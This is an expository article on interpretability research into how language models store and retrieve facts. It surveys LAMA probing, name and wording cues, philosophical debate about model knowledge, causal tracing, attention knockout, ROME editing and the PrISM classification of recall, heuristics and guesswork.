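# Factual recall and sentence completion in language models: are they separable, and what do probes of activations show about stored facts?

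## The question, and the parts of a language model it concerns

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict what comes next, given the start of a passage. Given "The capital of France is", almost any such model continues with "Paris".

There are two accounts of why a language model completes a prompt about the capital of France with "Paris". In the first, the model stored the fact that Paris is the capital of France during training, and the prompt makes the model retrieve it. In the second, the model produces the likeliest continuation, as it does for every prompt. It outputs "Paris" because "Paris" follows the words of the prompt in the training text far more often than anything else does, and on this account the word "fact" adds nothing to the explanation.

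The two accounts predict the same output for the capital of France, but different outputs for harder material, such as an oddly worded question or a person whom the training text mentions twice. They also lead to different expectations about hallucinations, the plausible false statements that models present as fact. If a model retrieves some answers and improvises others, engineers might be able to find that difference inside the model, but there may be no such difference if every answer is the same kind of continuation.

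### How a model gets to "Paris"

A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives "apple" as an example of a single token, while "unbelievable" is split into "un", "believ" and "able". Developers fix the vocabulary, the list of all tokens, before training starts; *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) puts its typical size at around 100,000. For the France prompt, the model returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. These probabilities, called the next-token distribution, are the model's whole output. Other software draws a token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps to produce a sentence or a page.

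The model turns a prompt into a distribution by computing on vectors, which are lists of numbers, often several thousand long. Each token starts as one vector, which a stack of layers changes step by step. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens. At the position of "is", for example, it can draw on the vectors for "capital" and "France" and give one more weight than the other. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer transforms the vector at each position separately.

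Each sublayer computes an update and adds it to the vector rather than overwriting it. A vector x becomes x + attention(x and the earlier positions), and the result, y, becomes y + MLP(y). The running sum is called the residual stream. Later layers can use what earlier layers added, and researchers can read or alter the sum at any point. In *Memory in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) report a common hypothesis that attention reads from the context while the MLP sublayers hold information stored during training, though they note that this division has exceptions.

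After the last layer, the model takes the final vector at the last position, h, and computes softmax(Wh + b). The matrix W has one row per vocabulary entry, so Wh + b gives one score per token. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the results sum to one. If "Paris" scores three points above "Lyon" after "The capital of France is", it is about twenty times as probable, since *e*³ is roughly 20. The token "a", which could begin "a city of two million people", is scored on the same scale, and nothing in this step marks a token as true.

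The numbers in W, b and all the sublayers are the model's weights. Training sets them, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next, while the activations are computed anew each time. So if a model stores a fact about France between prompts, the fact must be in the weights, and any trace of retrieving it must appear in the activations. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can supply from its weights alone, without documents or search tools.

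### What "it only predicts the next token" leaves open

During training, the penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty. In that sense, the familiar description of language models as next-token predictors is right, and *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) acknowledges that it fits current models at the level of mechanism.

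But the exercise fixes what the model should output and leaves open how it should work it out. A table counting which words followed which five-word strings would put "Paris" first. So would a program that looked up France in a list of countries, and so would a crude rule that names the city most often mentioned near the word "France". They would not all do well over a whole training corpus, because the table has no counts for strings that never occurred, and the crude rule gets Australia wrong, where Sydney is mentioned more often than Canberra. Training favours any mixture of methods that lowers the penalty, which can include looking up a fact where that helps and making a simple guess where a guess is good enough.

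Writing one token at a time also doesn't limit what the text can contain. The probability of any passage equals the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) points out that generating a document token by token is therefore statistically equivalent to generating it whole.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, imagine two systems, one trained to answer questions about baseball and one to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, but that description doesn't explain why the first answers well about the pitchers of the 1970s and badly about whisking an egg. They also ask where the reduction should stop, since a model is equally "just" a number cruncher and nobody finds that description useful. These arguments are not enough to show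 that models retrieve facts.

The baseball system might hold only denser associations between names, years and pitching terms, and it would still be unclear what form its content takes.

### Three senses of "separable"

Recall and sentence completion can be separate in a model's behaviour, in its computation or in its weights, and different evidence bears on each.

Behaviour is the easiest to test. Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). Many sentences express the same triple, and it can be read in either direction. A model that has the fact, and not just a familiar string, should complete "The French capital is" as well as the original prompt, and should supply "France" after "Paris is the capital of". Models often fail to do this. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model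 that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. According to *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026), models trained on "A is B" do not automatically answer "B is A", and facts are reliably extractable only if the training text stated them in diverse forms.

Consistent answers still don't show how the model reached them. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "Astrid Lindgren was born in". A model may answer "Sweden" because its weights hold information about this writer or because the name sounds Swedish, and either process may give the same answer however the prompt is worded. Recall, in the computational sense, means producing the object of a fact from what the weights hold about its subject. To show that recall is a distinct process, a researcher has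 to block or change particular activations and see whether the model loses recalled answers but can still guess and write ordinary prose.

Another question is whether facts and language ability are stored in the same weights. If a model lost a fact, or never stored it, and still wrote just as fluently, that would be evidence that they are separate. *Co-LMLM* (2026) takes the second approach, training models to fetch factual spans from an external index instead of storing them in their weights. Success would not settle the other two questions, because distinct processes can run on shared weights, and a model may still retrieve a fact from an external index under one wording but not another.

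### The LAMA test and the educated guess

Language models predate this dispute. In 2016, few people would have used a language model to look up facts. *A Neural Knowledge Language Model* (2016) argued that a larger corpus and a bigger model would hardly produce good factual knowledge, and proposed attaching a database of facts instead.

Three years later Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, tried using the model itself as the database. Their test, LAMA (for "language model analysis"), turns each triple into a sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___". They count a model as knowing the fact if it fills the gap correctly. The strongest model they tried was BERT-large, which, unlike today's chat models, was trained to restore hidden words from the text on both sides.

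On 34,039 facts from Wikidata, a public database, BERT-large's first choice was right 32.3% of the time. A conventional system that extracts triples from text scored 33.8% when given sentences stating the facts and generous help in matching names. The paper became famous for this near tie, but it is just as important that always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22.0%. For relations where every subject has its own object, as with countries and capitals, that method would have scored under 2%, while BERT-large scored 74.5%. This group contained only 937 facts and two relations, however. On dates of birth, BERT-large scored 1.4%.

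Petroni and colleagues called their scores a lower bound, because they used only one hand-written sentence per relation and a better wording might have drawn out more facts. They also warned that BERT might not be right "for the right reasons", since it could have learned which objects tend to appear near which subjects.

The first reply came within months, in *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019). It describes a quiz contestant who correctly gives French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, then gives Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. The second answer suggests that the contestant is guessing from the names. BERT made the same mistake about Ceccaldi. When Poerner and colleagues removed the questions whose answers the names gave away, the smaller BERT model's accuracy fell from 29.2% to 20.2%.

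Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, studied the effect of the prompt sentences rather than the names. They built a second set of facts with the same 41 relations, but with every possible answer equally common. BERT-large's precision dropped from 30.36% to 16.47%. The five answers it gave most often for each relation still made up over half its predictions, though the five most common correct answers now covered under 8% of the cases. Hiding the subject often changed the distribution of predictions very little. As a prompt for where someone *worked*, "was born in" scored 40% and "used to work in" scored 11%, because the places that "was born in" produced happened to match the answer key. They called the process "guided guessing".

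Both replies show that LAMA scores mix recall with simple guessing, but neither shows that recall is absent. On the evened-out set, always giving the most common answer would score about 1.7%, a tenth of BERT-large's score. Some of that gap could come from recall or from subtler guessing, and counting correct answers can't distinguish the two.

Current tests are much broader but measure the same kind of thing. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for all the facts they could give about 500 randomly chosen subjects of Wikipedia articles. The most accurate model was right in 92.8% of its statements, but no model produced more than 35% of the facts in the reference texts. However, models sometimes leave out facts they have stored. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 17.2% of the reference facts at low reasoning effort and 30.6% at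 high.

### Whether a model "knows"

Philosophers have objected to calling a correct completion knowledge. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) compares a human, Bob, with BOT, an imaginary question-answering system built around a language model. Both answer "Burundi" when asked which country lies south of Rwanda. Bob is telling another person something, and he could consult a book, ask around or go and look, whereas the bare model supplies likely words. Shanahan calls it "a profound category mistake" to confuse the fact that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with the fact that Burundi lies south of Rwanda. "Little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", for example, but the completed phrase states no fact that anyone could know.

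Shanahan accepts that a model "encodes" or "stores" knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does, which is compatible with the retrieval account of "Paris", but objects to saying that the model has beliefs. Shanahan also makes the stronger claim that the mechanisms inside a bare model cannot in themselves be sensitive to whether a word sequence is true. Researchers who train probes, small classifiers that read activations, have since looked for something close to such sensitivity. Finding it would not refute the argument outright, because the argument rests on the model having no access to a world against which to check its words.

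In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that the earlier paper was about when a word such as "belief" fits. He rejects many readers' interpretation that it called models mere predictors that could never have beliefs. In his view, "belief" fits better as systems gain abilities. A plain chatbot cannot go and check whether a pot is full, but a system with a camera, tools or a robot body comes closer to the situations in which people learned to use the word.

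Others would judge whether a model has beliefs by its behaviour alone. On the interpretationist view, a system has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour well enough by assuming that it has them and acts rationally on them. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, applied this view by asking models about the same case in 16 ways, from stating a probability to accepting a bet. They inferred a single degree of belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the outcomes correctly in 80 to 95% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. The cases were patients, games and social science experiments described in the prompt, so the result concerns coherent judgement more than stored facts. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) denies that the outputs come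 from a system that forms beliefs. The disagreement is partly about different questions, since the first position concerns what a system does and the second concerns how it comes to do it.

Whether a model knows a fact can depend on how knowledge is defined, as an example from Fierro and colleagues shows. They asked a Llama 3 model about platypuses. It answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. If knowledge is true belief within a consistent system of beliefs, the model does not know that platypuses are mammals, because its other answers contradict it. If knowledge is true belief with a justification, the model does know this, because it could explain the classification correctly step by step. It also knows this if knowledge is belief that mostly leads to correct predictions, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is nearly always right.

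Two more definitions in their list correspond to the computational and weight senses of "separable". The first requires that the believer reach the truth by aiming at it and not by luck. Fierro and colleagues suggest that distinguishing the mechanism for recall from the one for guessing could help to test this in a model. This definition was the most popular in their survey of 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. When asked whether language models currently know anything, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. The last definition treats knowledge as basic, something a system holds in a separate store. For a language model, that could mean a distinct component that holds its facts, and in 2024 they knew of nobody who had identified one.

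## How a stored fact reaches the next word

By 2024, nobody had identified a separate store of facts, but researchers had a fairly detailed account of how a model gets from a subject to one of its attributes. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) describes this process in three steps, using prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple".

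The first step happens at "Music", the last token of the subject, where MLP sublayers in the early layers add information about the company to the activation. Attention in these models cannot use later tokens, so nothing computed at "Music" can depend on the words "is owned by". The prompt could still continue with "was founded by" or "is based in", and the activation accumulates many attributes at once.

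Next, attention carries information about the relation, ownership, to the last position, "by". Attention in the upper layers then carries the attribute that fits this relation from the enriched activation at "Music" to "by". The output step scores every token in the vocabulary, and "Apple" scores highest.

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes much the same sequence as the field's standard account. The original evidence for that account comes from a few techniques that researchers first tried on GPT-2 XL (2019, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (2021, 6 billion parameters), both very small by current standards.

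### Keys and values in an MLP layer

The first step depends on what an MLP sublayer can hold. Leaving out some constant terms, its output for one token is

output = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where x is the activation that enters the sublayer. Each kᵢ is a vector of the same length as x, called a key, and each vᵢ is another vector of that length, called a value. The dot product x · kᵢ multiplies the matching entries of x and kᵢ and adds up the results, so it is large when x points the same way as the key. The function f is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The sublayer thus compares x with every key and adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match. The keys and values are part of the model's weights.

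Suppose that activations have only two entries and that x = (2, 1). If the keys are (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (½, 0), their dot products with x are 3, −1 and 1, which f turns into 3, 0 and 1. If the values are (0, 2), (5, 5) and (1, −1), the output is 3 × (0, 2) + 0 × (5, 5) + 1 × (1, −1) = (1, 5). The model adds this to x, which becomes (3, 6). If the output step scores "Lyon" by the first entry and "Paris" by the second, the update changes their scores from 2 and 1 to 3 and 6, which makes "Paris" about twenty times as probable as "Lyon".

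Real sublayers have thousands of these pairs, usually four times as many as x has entries, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues studied which text activates the pairs in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. They sampled 160 keys and retrieved, for each, the 25 openings of training sentences that matched it best. Graduate students found at least one repeated pattern in the openings for every key. The patterns mostly concerned wording in the lower layers, such as text ending in "substitutes", and more often concerned a topic in the upper layers, such as television shows.

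To interpret a value, they passed it through the output step as if it were a final activation, which gives a probability for every token. In the upper layers, the value's top token matched the word that followed the key's best-matching example in at most 3.5% of key-value pairs, compared with 0.0004% by chance. In one of the clearest cases, the value's top token was "part", which fitted 92% of the examples that best matched its key, including one that ended "owing in large".

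This pair is a memory in the technical sense, but it stores a stock phrase. The key-value formula therefore doesn't favour retrieval over sentence completion, since a fact and a familiar phrase can both take the form of a pattern and the token that tends to follow it. Matching one pair with one fact is also hard. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the pairs in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any value in it.

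### Restoring one activation at a time

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a method for finding which activations a factual answer depends on. The model processes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" three times. In the first run, it predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all the activations. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens before the first layer, and the probability of "Seattle" falls. In the third, they keep the noise but overwrite one activation, at one token and one layer, with its saved copy. If the probability recovers, that activation carried information about the answer.

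The total effect of the noise is P(clean) − P(corrupted), and the indirect effect of one activation is P(restored) − P(corrupted), where P is the probability of the correct object. In one trace of a Space Needle prompt, the noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one activation raised it to 0.401, that activation's indirect effect would be 0.4.

Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation, at the last token of the subject in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Restoring activations at the last position of the prompt in the last layers also raised the correct answer's probability, as expected, because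 the model computes its output from there.

To test what the MLP sublayers contribute, the researchers restored an activation at the subject but held the MLP outputs at that token in their corrupted state. Restoring the lowest layers then had little effect, but restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. Holding the attention outputs in their corrupted state made no such difference. So in the lowest layers the activation identifies the subject but doesn't yet contain the answer, and the MLP sublayers in the middle layers have to supply it.

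### Blocking attention and reading the layers

Causal tracing does not show how the answer gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. Only attention moves information between tokens, so in 2023 Geva and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions, a method they called attention knockout. They set the attention scores between those positions to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero, and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell. They tested GPT-2 XL on 1,209 prompts and GPT-J on 1,199, using only prompts that each model had completed correctly.

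Stopping the last position from reading the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the predicted word by up to 60%. Stopping it from reading the other words, which express the relation, reduced the probability by 35 to 45%, with the effect in earlier layers. The last position read the relation before the subject, whichever came first in the prompt. Each test blocked several neighbouring layers, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because information can get around a single blocked layer.

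To see what the activations contained, they used the logit lens, which a blogger writing as Nostalgebraist described in 2020. It applies the model's output step to an activation from an earlier layer, as though the computation had ended there, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. At the end of "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor", "Tony" and "Stark". For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the list included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

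The second list shows how loosely the study defines "attribute". Any uncommon word in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject counts. By this measure, nearly half of the top 50 tokens at the end of the subject were attributes in the upper layers. When the researchers cancelled ten consecutive early MLP sublayers, that share fell by about 88%, while cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30%. This is good evidence that early MLP sublayers add material about the subject, but it can't show that the material consists of facts, since related words would score just as well.

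The model must then select the answer that fits the relation. Geva and colleagues applied the lens to the updates that attention adds at the last position. For 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 XL, at least one of these updates had the model's eventual answer as its top token. That answer had ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own activation, so attention did more than copy the leading candidate. In 30.2% of these cases, the weights of an attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention sublayer, themselves linked the subject to the answer. Facts in GPT-2 XL, the model where the case for MLP storage began, are therefore not confined to MLP weights.

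*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) tested the last two steps in newer models by transplanting activations between prompts. The models were Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-2 and two versions of Llama 3, with about 3 to 8 billion parameters each. One such transplant replaces the activation at the last position of a prompt for the capital of France with one from a prompt for the language of Japan. If the transplant carried a finished answer, the model should output "Japanese". In the middle layers it usually output "French", which applies the new relation to the old country. At each model's best layer, this happened in 79 to 86% of cases, and the transplanted answer appeared in at most 11%.

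The transplant carried the answer over only in later layers. Across the four models, transplanting the activation at the last position transferred the relation 10 to 16 layers before it transferred the country. The country was already available at its own token in the early layers, where replacing its activation, for instance France with Japan, changed the answer to match in 90 to 100% of cases. The experiment used short fill-in-the-blank prompts, so the same timing may not hold for long answers.

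### Whether editing a fact shows where it is stored

Meng and colleagues also tried to change facts in the weights. Their method, ROME (rank-one model editing), alters the matrix that holds the values of one MLP sublayer. Call this matrix M, and let k be the list of match strengths, f(x · kᵢ), that the sublayer computes for a subject such as the Space Needle. The sublayer's output is then Mk. ROME searches for an output v that would make the model answer "Paris" instead of "Seattle", and replaces M with

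M′ = M + (v − Mk)uᵀ / (uᵀk), where u = C⁻¹k.

Multiplying M′ by k gives Mk + (v − Mk) = v, as intended. The matrix C summarises the sublayer's match strengths on Wikipedia text, and including it keeps the change small for other subjects.

On 10,000 test facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after a ROME edit and 99.6% of the time after ordinary further training of one layer. But on a harder test with invented facts, ROME edits still worked when the prompt was reworded and left answers about other subjects unchanged, while the other methods tested achieved only one of the two. Meng and colleagues took the success of ROME as support for their view that MLP sublayers in the middle layers store facts.

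If that inference is sound, an edit should work best in the layer where tracing locates the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J and found almost no relation between tracing results and edit success. Tracing located many facts in layers well outside the range that ROME-style methods edit. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in how well an edit worked, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual target, edits worked slightly worse for facts with stronger traces.

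Tracing may predict edit success poorly in part because ROME works at nearly every layer. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variance in edit success. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the fact was stored before the edit.

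They thought causal tracing was still useful for answering a different question, where activations carry a fact during a run, and that it had correctly drawn attention to the last token of the subject. They suggested that an edit in one layer can override what the model accumulates in others: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject before the model can answer. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let only selected layers process "Angela Merkel" and fed the layers in between activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still output "German", the layers in between were unnecessary.

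The experiment used 2,000 prompts each for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. On average, the subject's activation needed no further processing after about layer 5 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen. Almost no fact came from a single layer, and the necessary layers were not all adjacent in 33% of cases for Llama and 79% for Qwen. An edit could succeed by disturbing any necessary layer, whether or not that layer holds the fact, which would explain the mismatch that Hase and colleagues found.

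For about 80% of facts, Hochman and colleagues also found a second, longer and deeper set of layers that could produce the same answer. These sets appear when researchers interfere with the model, and it is unclear whether the model uses them in an ordinary run.

Other work from 2026 also provides evidence against each fact being stored in a single place. In an example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), causal tracing located the Eiffel Tower's city at layer 16 for one prompt wording, layer 12 for another and layer 20 for a third. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with editing in two models that fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, tracing predicted the best layers to edit almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98. In the other, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits also worked in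 many layers where tracing found little. How closely tracing and editing agree therefore depends on the model.

### Facts and grammar in the same machinery

A stronger version of the storage claim was that a few neurons contain each fact. A neuron here is one key-value pair with its match strength. In 2022, Dai and colleagues reported finding two to five "knowledge neurons" per relational fact. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, they found the same neuron for every pair of a noun with "these" or "those", and another neuron for most pairs with "this" or "that". The neurons for grammar were in the same top layers as those for facts and were about as concentrated.

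Switching off the plural neuron made "two" and "several" less likely before plural nouns. It also made "scattered" less likely, which is not a plural word but often comes before one. The neuron therefore seems to track which words occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Switching off such neurons rarely changed the outcome, reversing at most 5.2% of the model's grammatical choices. In earlier tests on facts, neuron editing had success rates from 1.66% to 47.86%, depending on the model and the data.

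ROME did far better on the edited sentence, but its edits did not always carry over to related sentences. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still treated Ottawa as the capital in another sentence. After an edit that replaced "dentist" with "lawyer", the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. Niu and colleagues concluded that MLP sublayers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge.

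The edit in the capital example worked in only one direction, but that may reflect how models store facts, because unedited models often can't turn "A is B" into "B is A" either. The key-value formula also suggests why the toothache edit failed, because "toothache" and "tooth pain" give the sublayer different inputs and may match different keys. Both points support the claim that the model retrieves something, but they also imply that what it retrieves depends on the wording and direction of the prompt, which is less than most people mean by knowing a fact.

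It is harder to say how far factual recall overlaps with grammar. Niu and colleagues found that causal traces of grammatical choices lacked a clear division between an early MLP site and a late attention site, but so did many traces of facts. Five of the eight kinds of prompt in Agarwal's experiment concerned word forms or opposites, such as the past tense of "walk", and the relation still began to determine the output before the specific word did. A model may use one general procedure to apply a relation to an item, whether the item is a country or a verb, since the past tense of "go" is as arbitrary as the name of a capital.

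### Newer model families

Most of the early studies used GPT-type models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (September 2025), Choe, Cho and colleagues repeated the main tests on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with 100 correctly answered facts for each. GPT and most Llama models relied on early MLP sublayers, as in the earlier studies. In the Qwen2.5 models and the DeepSeek models built on them, restoring early attention outputs at the end of the subject also had a large effect, in some models larger than restoring the MLP outputs.

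Choe and colleagues then held selected sublayers in their corrupted state, as Meng and colleagues had done. They chose the layers where the effects were most concentrated and measured how much of the recovery disappeared.

| Model | Loss when MLP stays corrupted | Loss when attention stays corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 89% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | 84% | 8% |
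| DeepSeek-R1 model built on Qwen (1.5B) | 84% | about 0% |

This test points to the MLP sublayers in every family, including Qwen. A third test, which removed the sublayers' outputs entirely, again pointed to early attention in most Qwen models. Choe and colleagues trust the third test more, because information can bypass a single disabled attention sublayer, and they conclude that Qwen stores many facts in attention. Early attention might instead only assemble the pieces of a name, such as "Space", "Need" and "le", before the MLP sublayers look it up, but Qwen's pattern remained when they tested single-token subjects.

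Their own results don't divide neatly by model family either. Llama-3.2-3B depended on early attention in the removal test, and one of the DeepSeek models gave inconsistent results. No single design feature, such as the number of attention heads or vocabulary size, explained the differences. The test results are more consistent about where retrieval happens, at the end of the subject in the early layers, than about which sublayer contributes most to it.

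Later studies mostly also found a strong role for MLP sublayers. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced the original tracing results on Gemma-2-2B. *Moir* (2026) traced MLP layers in three more families and found that the effect was sharply concentrated in Qwen3-8B, earliest in Llama-3.1 and most spread out in OLMo2. Training Qwen3 to follow instructions moved the effect's peak from layer 8 to layer 14. Because *Moir* traced only MLP layers, its results can't show whether attention matters more in Qwen.

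LLaDA works quite differently, by filling in hidden tokens, but shows a similar pattern. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), restoring only the early MLP layers gave a score of 0.917, compared with 0.967 for restoring all of them and 0.207 for restoring only the late ones.

Information can also reach the last position by two routes at once. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied facts that change over time. Unlike in the simple case of France and Paris, the model has to select among several stored objects, and the date in the prompt determines which is right. In four open-weight models, the date adjusted the activation at the end of the subject and also affected the last position directly. The effects of the two routes added up, and both were involved for most prompts.

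### What retrieval delivers

These experiments establish that the model has a retrieval step specific to the subject, which makes recall separable in the computational sense. Adding noise to the subject's tokens removes the answer, and restoring one activation at the right place brings much of it back. Replacing the activation for France with the one for Japan at that place changes "Paris" to "Tokyo", and blocking attention to the subject makes the answer less likely. If the model simply followed "The capital of" with a frequently mentioned city, its answer would not depend on the subject in this way.

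The retrieved attribute reaches the last position as an update to a vector, and the model adds it to the same running sum that carries information about grammar and style. The update raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others, but "Apple" still has to score higher than every other token. Retrieval is therefore one way a model works out the most likely continuation, and the two accounts of "Paris" are compatible for facts that the model retrieves.

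It is unclear how many of a model's answers take this route. Most of these studies kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, and a correct answer can also come from a guess. Saynova and colleagues addressed the problem of guesses by sorting predictions into four scenarios. No step in the route checks whether the attribute is true, so a false answer can reach the last position in the same way as a true one.

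## Telling recall from guesswork and ordinary continuation

When a model completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", it may be recalling her birthplace or guessing from her name. The early tracing studies kept every correct answer, so if recall and guessing appear differently in the activations, those studies averaged over two processes. If the two look the same there, it is hard to justify calling only one of them recall.

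### Cues in names and in wording

Poerner and colleagues used two filters to find LAMA questions whose answers could be guessed from a name. The first removed questions whose answer is part of the subject's name, such as which company makes the Fiat Multipla. These made up 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers. The second used BERT's own associations with names. For example, they dropped the question about Jean Marais's native language if BERT ranked French among its top three answers when prompted for the language in which "Jean" is a common name. This filter removed 58% of the native-language questions.

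The removed questions were easy for BERT mainly because of how the names are spelled. One version of E-BERT, a modified model, receives a single vector for each person in place of the spelled-out name. Its accuracy fell only from 29.1% to 28.2% after the filtering, while BERT's fell by nine points. It is therefore unlikely that BERT's accuracy fell simply because the remaining questions were harder.

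The wording of a prompt can also suggest an answer. When Cao and colleagues hid the subject, BERT's predictions still had a correlation above 0.6 with its predictions for real subjects in more than half of the relations. They also put a solved example, such as "Obama was born in Hawaii", before the question. The example helped BERT produce a place rather than another kind of word, but the correct answer's rank among places rose or fell more or less at random.

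BERT is a small model from 2018, but irrelevant details in a prompt also affect what larger models write. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) found this in 13 leading models of the time in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*. The effect depends on what else the prompt contains. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) used prompts that connect a named person to the subject of the fact. Replacing English names with Arabic, Japanese, Korean or Chinese ones typically changed accuracy by about one percentage point or less in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

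### Four kinds of prediction

Saynova and colleagues sorted predictions by how the model had probably made them, so they could trace each kind separately. Their method, PrISM, applies three tests.

The prediction must complete a fact, so the prompt has to give a subject and a relation, and the predicted word has to be of the right type. After "was born in", for example, a place name qualifies but "the" does not. The model must also be confident, as measured by consistency rather than probability. The same answer has to be among its top three predictions for at least five paraphrases, such as "was born in" and "is originally from".

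The last test is whether the answer could rest on surface cues. A spelling filter catches cases such as "Olre Hellspirit was originally from", which GPT-2 XL completed with "Hell". A name filter prompts the model for the country or city where the name is common. A wording filter replaces the subject with "he", "she" or "it" and checks whether the same answer is still among the model's top ten predictions. Saynova and colleagues also used the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page to estimate whether the model was likely to have memorised the fact.

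They used these tests to build a set of examples for each of four scenarios. They did this separately for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, because one model may not have memorised what another has.

| Scenario | Which examples qualify | Example from GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language modelling | Wikipedia sentences that start with the article's subject and continue with an ordinary word | "Nara also enjoyed success in" → "the" |
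| Guesswork | Real but obscure subjects; the answer appears for only one paraphrase | "Joseph Clay was originally from" → "Ohio" (correct: Philadelphia) |
| Heuristic recall | Invented subjects; the answer is confident and fits exactly one type of cue | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" → "Ukraine" |
| Exact recall | Better-known real subjects; the answer is confident and correct, and no filter flags it | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" |

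The invented subjects came from an online fantasy name generator, and a search of Wikidata confirmed that none matched a real entity. A model can't have memorised the citizenship of Serok Nuvrome, so a confident answer must come from something other than recall.

These rules would probably exclude Astrid Lindgren, because if the model associates her name with Sweden, the name filter flags the answer even if the model has also memorised her birthplace. PrISM collects clear examples of each process rather than classifying every answer. Clear examples of exact recall were scarce, and the 1,322 prompts from GPT-2 XL covered only 191 different facts.

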